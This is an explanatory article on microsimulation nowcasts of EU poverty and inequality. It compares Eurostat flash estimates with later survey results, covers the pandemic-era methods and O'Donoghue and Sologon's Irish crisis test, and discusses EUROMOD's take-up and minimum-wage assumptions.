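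In the 2020 report, the width of the interval depends only on the sampling error of EU-SILC. A change in the poverty rate had to exceed 0.4 percentage points in Germany to be significant, but 1.6 in Sweden. The interval leaves out errors in the wage indices, the choice of who loses a job, and the benefit calculations. If these model errors are independent of the sampling error and typically just as large, a 95% interval for the survey result would contain it only about 83% of the time. Eurostat said in 2020 that it might add model error to the calculation.

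The headline for the EU as a whole is usually a single number. The May 2026 figure for 2025 was 16.4%, a rise of 0.1 points that Eurostat described as not statistically significant.

### How close were past estimates?

Eurostat estimated that the EU poverty rate fell by 0.2 percentage points in 2023, which implies a rate of 16.0%. EU Reporter's *At-risk-of-poverty rate remains stable in the EU*, a reprint of a Eurostat news item, gives the 2023 survey result for comparison, along with the flash estimate for 2024.

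| Income year | Previous survey result | Flash estimate | Later survey result | Flash error | No-change error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 16.2% | 16.0% | 16.2% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 16.2% | 16.1% | 16.3% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2025 | 16.3% | 16.4% | not yet published | | |

Repeating the previous result would have been more accurate than the estimates in both years, though two years of rounded figures are very weak evidence. Eurostat had called both estimated changes insignificant, and this was right, since the survey found little change. An error of 0.2 points is small but represents almost 900,000 people.

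These were also quiet years, in which any sensible method would do well. Averaging across the EU makes the task easier still, because overestimates in some countries can offset underestimates in others. Microsimulation should outperform the no-change forecast most in years with major shocks or reforms.

### The pandemic

Eurostat would normally have waited until the following year to estimate 2020 incomes, but because of the pandemic it planned to release some estimates within 2020, using a modified method described in *Advanced Estimates 2020*. The flash estimates followed in the summer of 2021. *Early estimates on income and poverty during the pandemic* (Leulescu, 2021) presented them that July and identified labour transitions as the focus of the new method. The standard model moved people between work and unemployment, but in 2020 millions of workers kept their jobs while the state paid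 part of their wages. The model therefore had to include short-time work and income lost during lockdowns.

When the pandemic began, the latest representative survey available to researchers in Belgium was even older, covering incomes in 2017. One team used an online survey from the first lockdown to estimate who was likely to go on temporary unemployment, then adjusted the totals to match social security records. Others assigned temporary unemployment at random within groups of workers. Janssens and Marchal compared these and several other Belgian exercises and found broadly similar conclusions. This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because most of the studies used the same survey and the same tax and benefit model, so they could share the same errors. Janssens and Marchal planned to compare the estimates with observed incomes later in the project.

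*The COVID-19 resilience of a continental welfare regime*, a study of Luxembourg, found that the country's existing benefits and new support measures protected household incomes and limited the rise in inequality.

Later evidence for 2020 concerns the direction of change more than its size. Mahler, Yonzan and Lakner (2022) combined income data from statistical offices with phone surveys, national accounts and published estimates. They found that inequality within countries changed fairly little in 2020 and fell in many high-income countries, which supports the general finding that government aid offset much of the shock. This is not a fully independent check, because the published estimates they used for some countries may come from microsimulation.

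The OECD working paper *Nowcasting and provisional estimates of income inequality using microsimulation techniques* reports that a growing number of statistical offices use these methods. It also includes provisional 2020 inequality estimates for selected countries, which the OECD compiled with Eurostat and the national offices. The paper came out in February 2023, nearly 26 months after the end of 2020, so collecting estimates from many countries can use up most of the time a nowcast saves.

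Countries use different methods. In Britain, the ONS used a microsimulation model for its provisional inequality figures for the year to March 2020. For the EU's 2019 estimates, Sweden used its own model, the Netherlands used provisional administrative records, and Romania asked households about their current income. The Dutch approach avoids most of the assumptions about jobs and benefits, but it requires records that become available quickly.

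### A test on the Irish financial crisis

O'Donoghue and Sologon tested microsimulation on an earlier crisis whose outcome they knew. They used Irish incomes from 2007 to estimate the distributions for 2008 and 2009. Ireland lost 14% of its jobs between 2007 and 2011, the largest fall in the EU.

They compared two ways of updating employment. The *transition-matrix* method uses only a person's age and sex. The computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the person works if

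u < p*

where p* is the current employment rate of people of that age and sex. A *calibrated* simulation also considers characteristics such as education, children and marital status. In a simple version, the person works if

u < (p*/p) × p(X)

where p is the group's old employment rate and p(X) the probability for someone with characteristics X. If the group's rate falls from 80% to 72%, every probability falls by a tenth, so someone with a 95% chance of working now has 85.5%, and someone with a 50% chance has 45%. O’Donoghue and Sologon's model is more elaborate and also matches published totals for occupation and industry.

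They conclude that the calibrated model performs better, but its advantage is smaller than it looks. Both methods make similar errors about which people remain in work. For example, 31% of working men in 2009 had only upper secondary education, and both methods predict 37%. The calibrated model reproduces the mix of industries almost perfectly because it receives the industry totals as inputs, while the simpler method keeps the old mix.

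The choice of formula for earnings makes a larger difference. With lognormal earnings, both methods overestimate women's average earnings by 19%. With the Singh–Maddala distribution, the calibrated model is only 2% too high, while the transition-matrix method is 7% too low. For men, both are 2% too high. The shape of the women's earnings distribution still differs significantly from the survey in every version.

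The results for the whole income distribution are more informative. Market income is income before taxes and benefits, and the two middle rows show how much benefits and taxes reduce the Gini index.

| | 2007 survey | 2009 nowcast from 2007 data | 2009 nowcast from 2008 data | 2009 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index, market income | 0.475 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 0.486 |
| Reduction from benefits | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.160 |
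| Reduction from taxes | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Gini index, disposable income | 0.289 | 0.281 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

(The paper labels some of these columns as confidence bounds, apparently by mistake. The figures add up only if the columns refer to the years of the starting data.)

Starting from 2007, the nowcast of inequality in disposable income was 0.013 too high, compared with 0.021 for a forecast of no change. For market income, the nowcast's error was 0.017, larger than the 0.011 from assuming no change. The improvement therefore came from the tax and benefit calculations, which only slightly overestimated the increase in redistribution since 2007, at 0.036 instead of 0.033. The simulated job losses and wages made market incomes too unequal.

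The nowcast from 2008 data matches the final index exactly, but partly by luck. It overestimates the inequality of market income by 0.007 and the effect of benefits by 0.006, and the two errors almost cancel out.

O'Donoghue and Sologon also judge their nowcasts by whether they fall within the survey's confidence intervals, but those intervals are unreliable. The interval for disposable income in 2008 runs from 0.282 to 0.294, which excludes the survey's own estimate of 0.279 but includes the nowcast of 0.285.

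Another of their tests found that the relationship between people's characteristics and their chance of having a job changed significantly from one year to the next. A model that learns this relationship from old data will therefore assign jobs to some of the wrong people, however well it is calibrated to the total number of jobs.

### Compared with the statistical models

Microsimulation needs only one survey and the current rules, not a long series of past distributions, so it avoids estimating hundreds of coefficients from 59 years of data. It also produces complete household records, so quantiles can't cross, the median needs no separate estimate, and every index comes from the same incomes.

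EUROMOD can include a benefit that has never existed before. When Austria introduced a large family tax credit in 2019, no regression on earlier years could have estimated its effect, but EUROMOD could apply the new rule to every family in the survey. Eurostat can also change only the policies and leave jobs and wages as they were. In Lithuania, this exercise showed that the 2019 policy changes raised incomes by 13.4% at the first decile and 2.3% at the ninth. A model that forecasts the curve from GDP and unemployment cannot isolate the effects of policy in this way.

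EUROMOD generally assumes that people claim all the benefits they are entitled to, with corrections for some benefits in some countries. In the invented household, if Ben doesn't claim unemployment benefit, disposable income in 2025 is 38,620 instead of 44,643. If a new benefit would lift 2% of the population out of poverty with full take-up, but only 70% of eligible people claim it, the estimated poverty rate is 0.6 points too low, which is three times the error in the recent EU estimates.

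Much of this error cancels when Eurostat subtracts one simulated year from the next, provided the benefit is an old one that the same share of people fails to claim in both years. None of it cancels when the benefit is new. Microsimulation is therefore most exposed to take-up errors in the reforms where it has the clearest advantage over a regression. In the Austrian case, the model assumed that families deducted the whole credit in the first year, and Eurostat warned that this could exaggerate the effect.

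The model's treatment of Spain's minimum wage shows how a simple rule can distort the estimated distribution. The minimum wage rose by 22.3% in 2019, and the model raised the pay of everyone at or below the old minimum of €859 a month by that percentage. Someone who earned €859 would receive €1,050. The description suggests that the rule did not cover people slightly above the old minimum. If so, someone who earned €900 would get only the general wage increase and end up earning less than the person who had earned €859. A worker on €500 would get €611, although an employer who ignored the old minimum might ignore the new one too. This adjustment was the main reason for the estimated fall in Spanish poverty, though the model still predicted a smaller fall without it.

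Surveys underreport income from capital and self-employment, contain little about informal work, and miss some incomes entirely. An office can scale up the recorded amounts to match the national accounts, but this gives all the missing money to households that reported some. The office may then calculate tax on income on which people actually pay none. Statistical models that use the same surveys also miss these incomes, but they don't need to assume that people pay every tax they owe.

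Finally, a single microsimulation gives one distribution rather than the thousands of possible distributions that a Bayesian model gives. An office could repeat the whole calculation with different samples of households, job losses and imputed wages, and report the range of results. It would also have to vary the take-up rates and wage indices, because simulations that all assume full take-up would share the same error.
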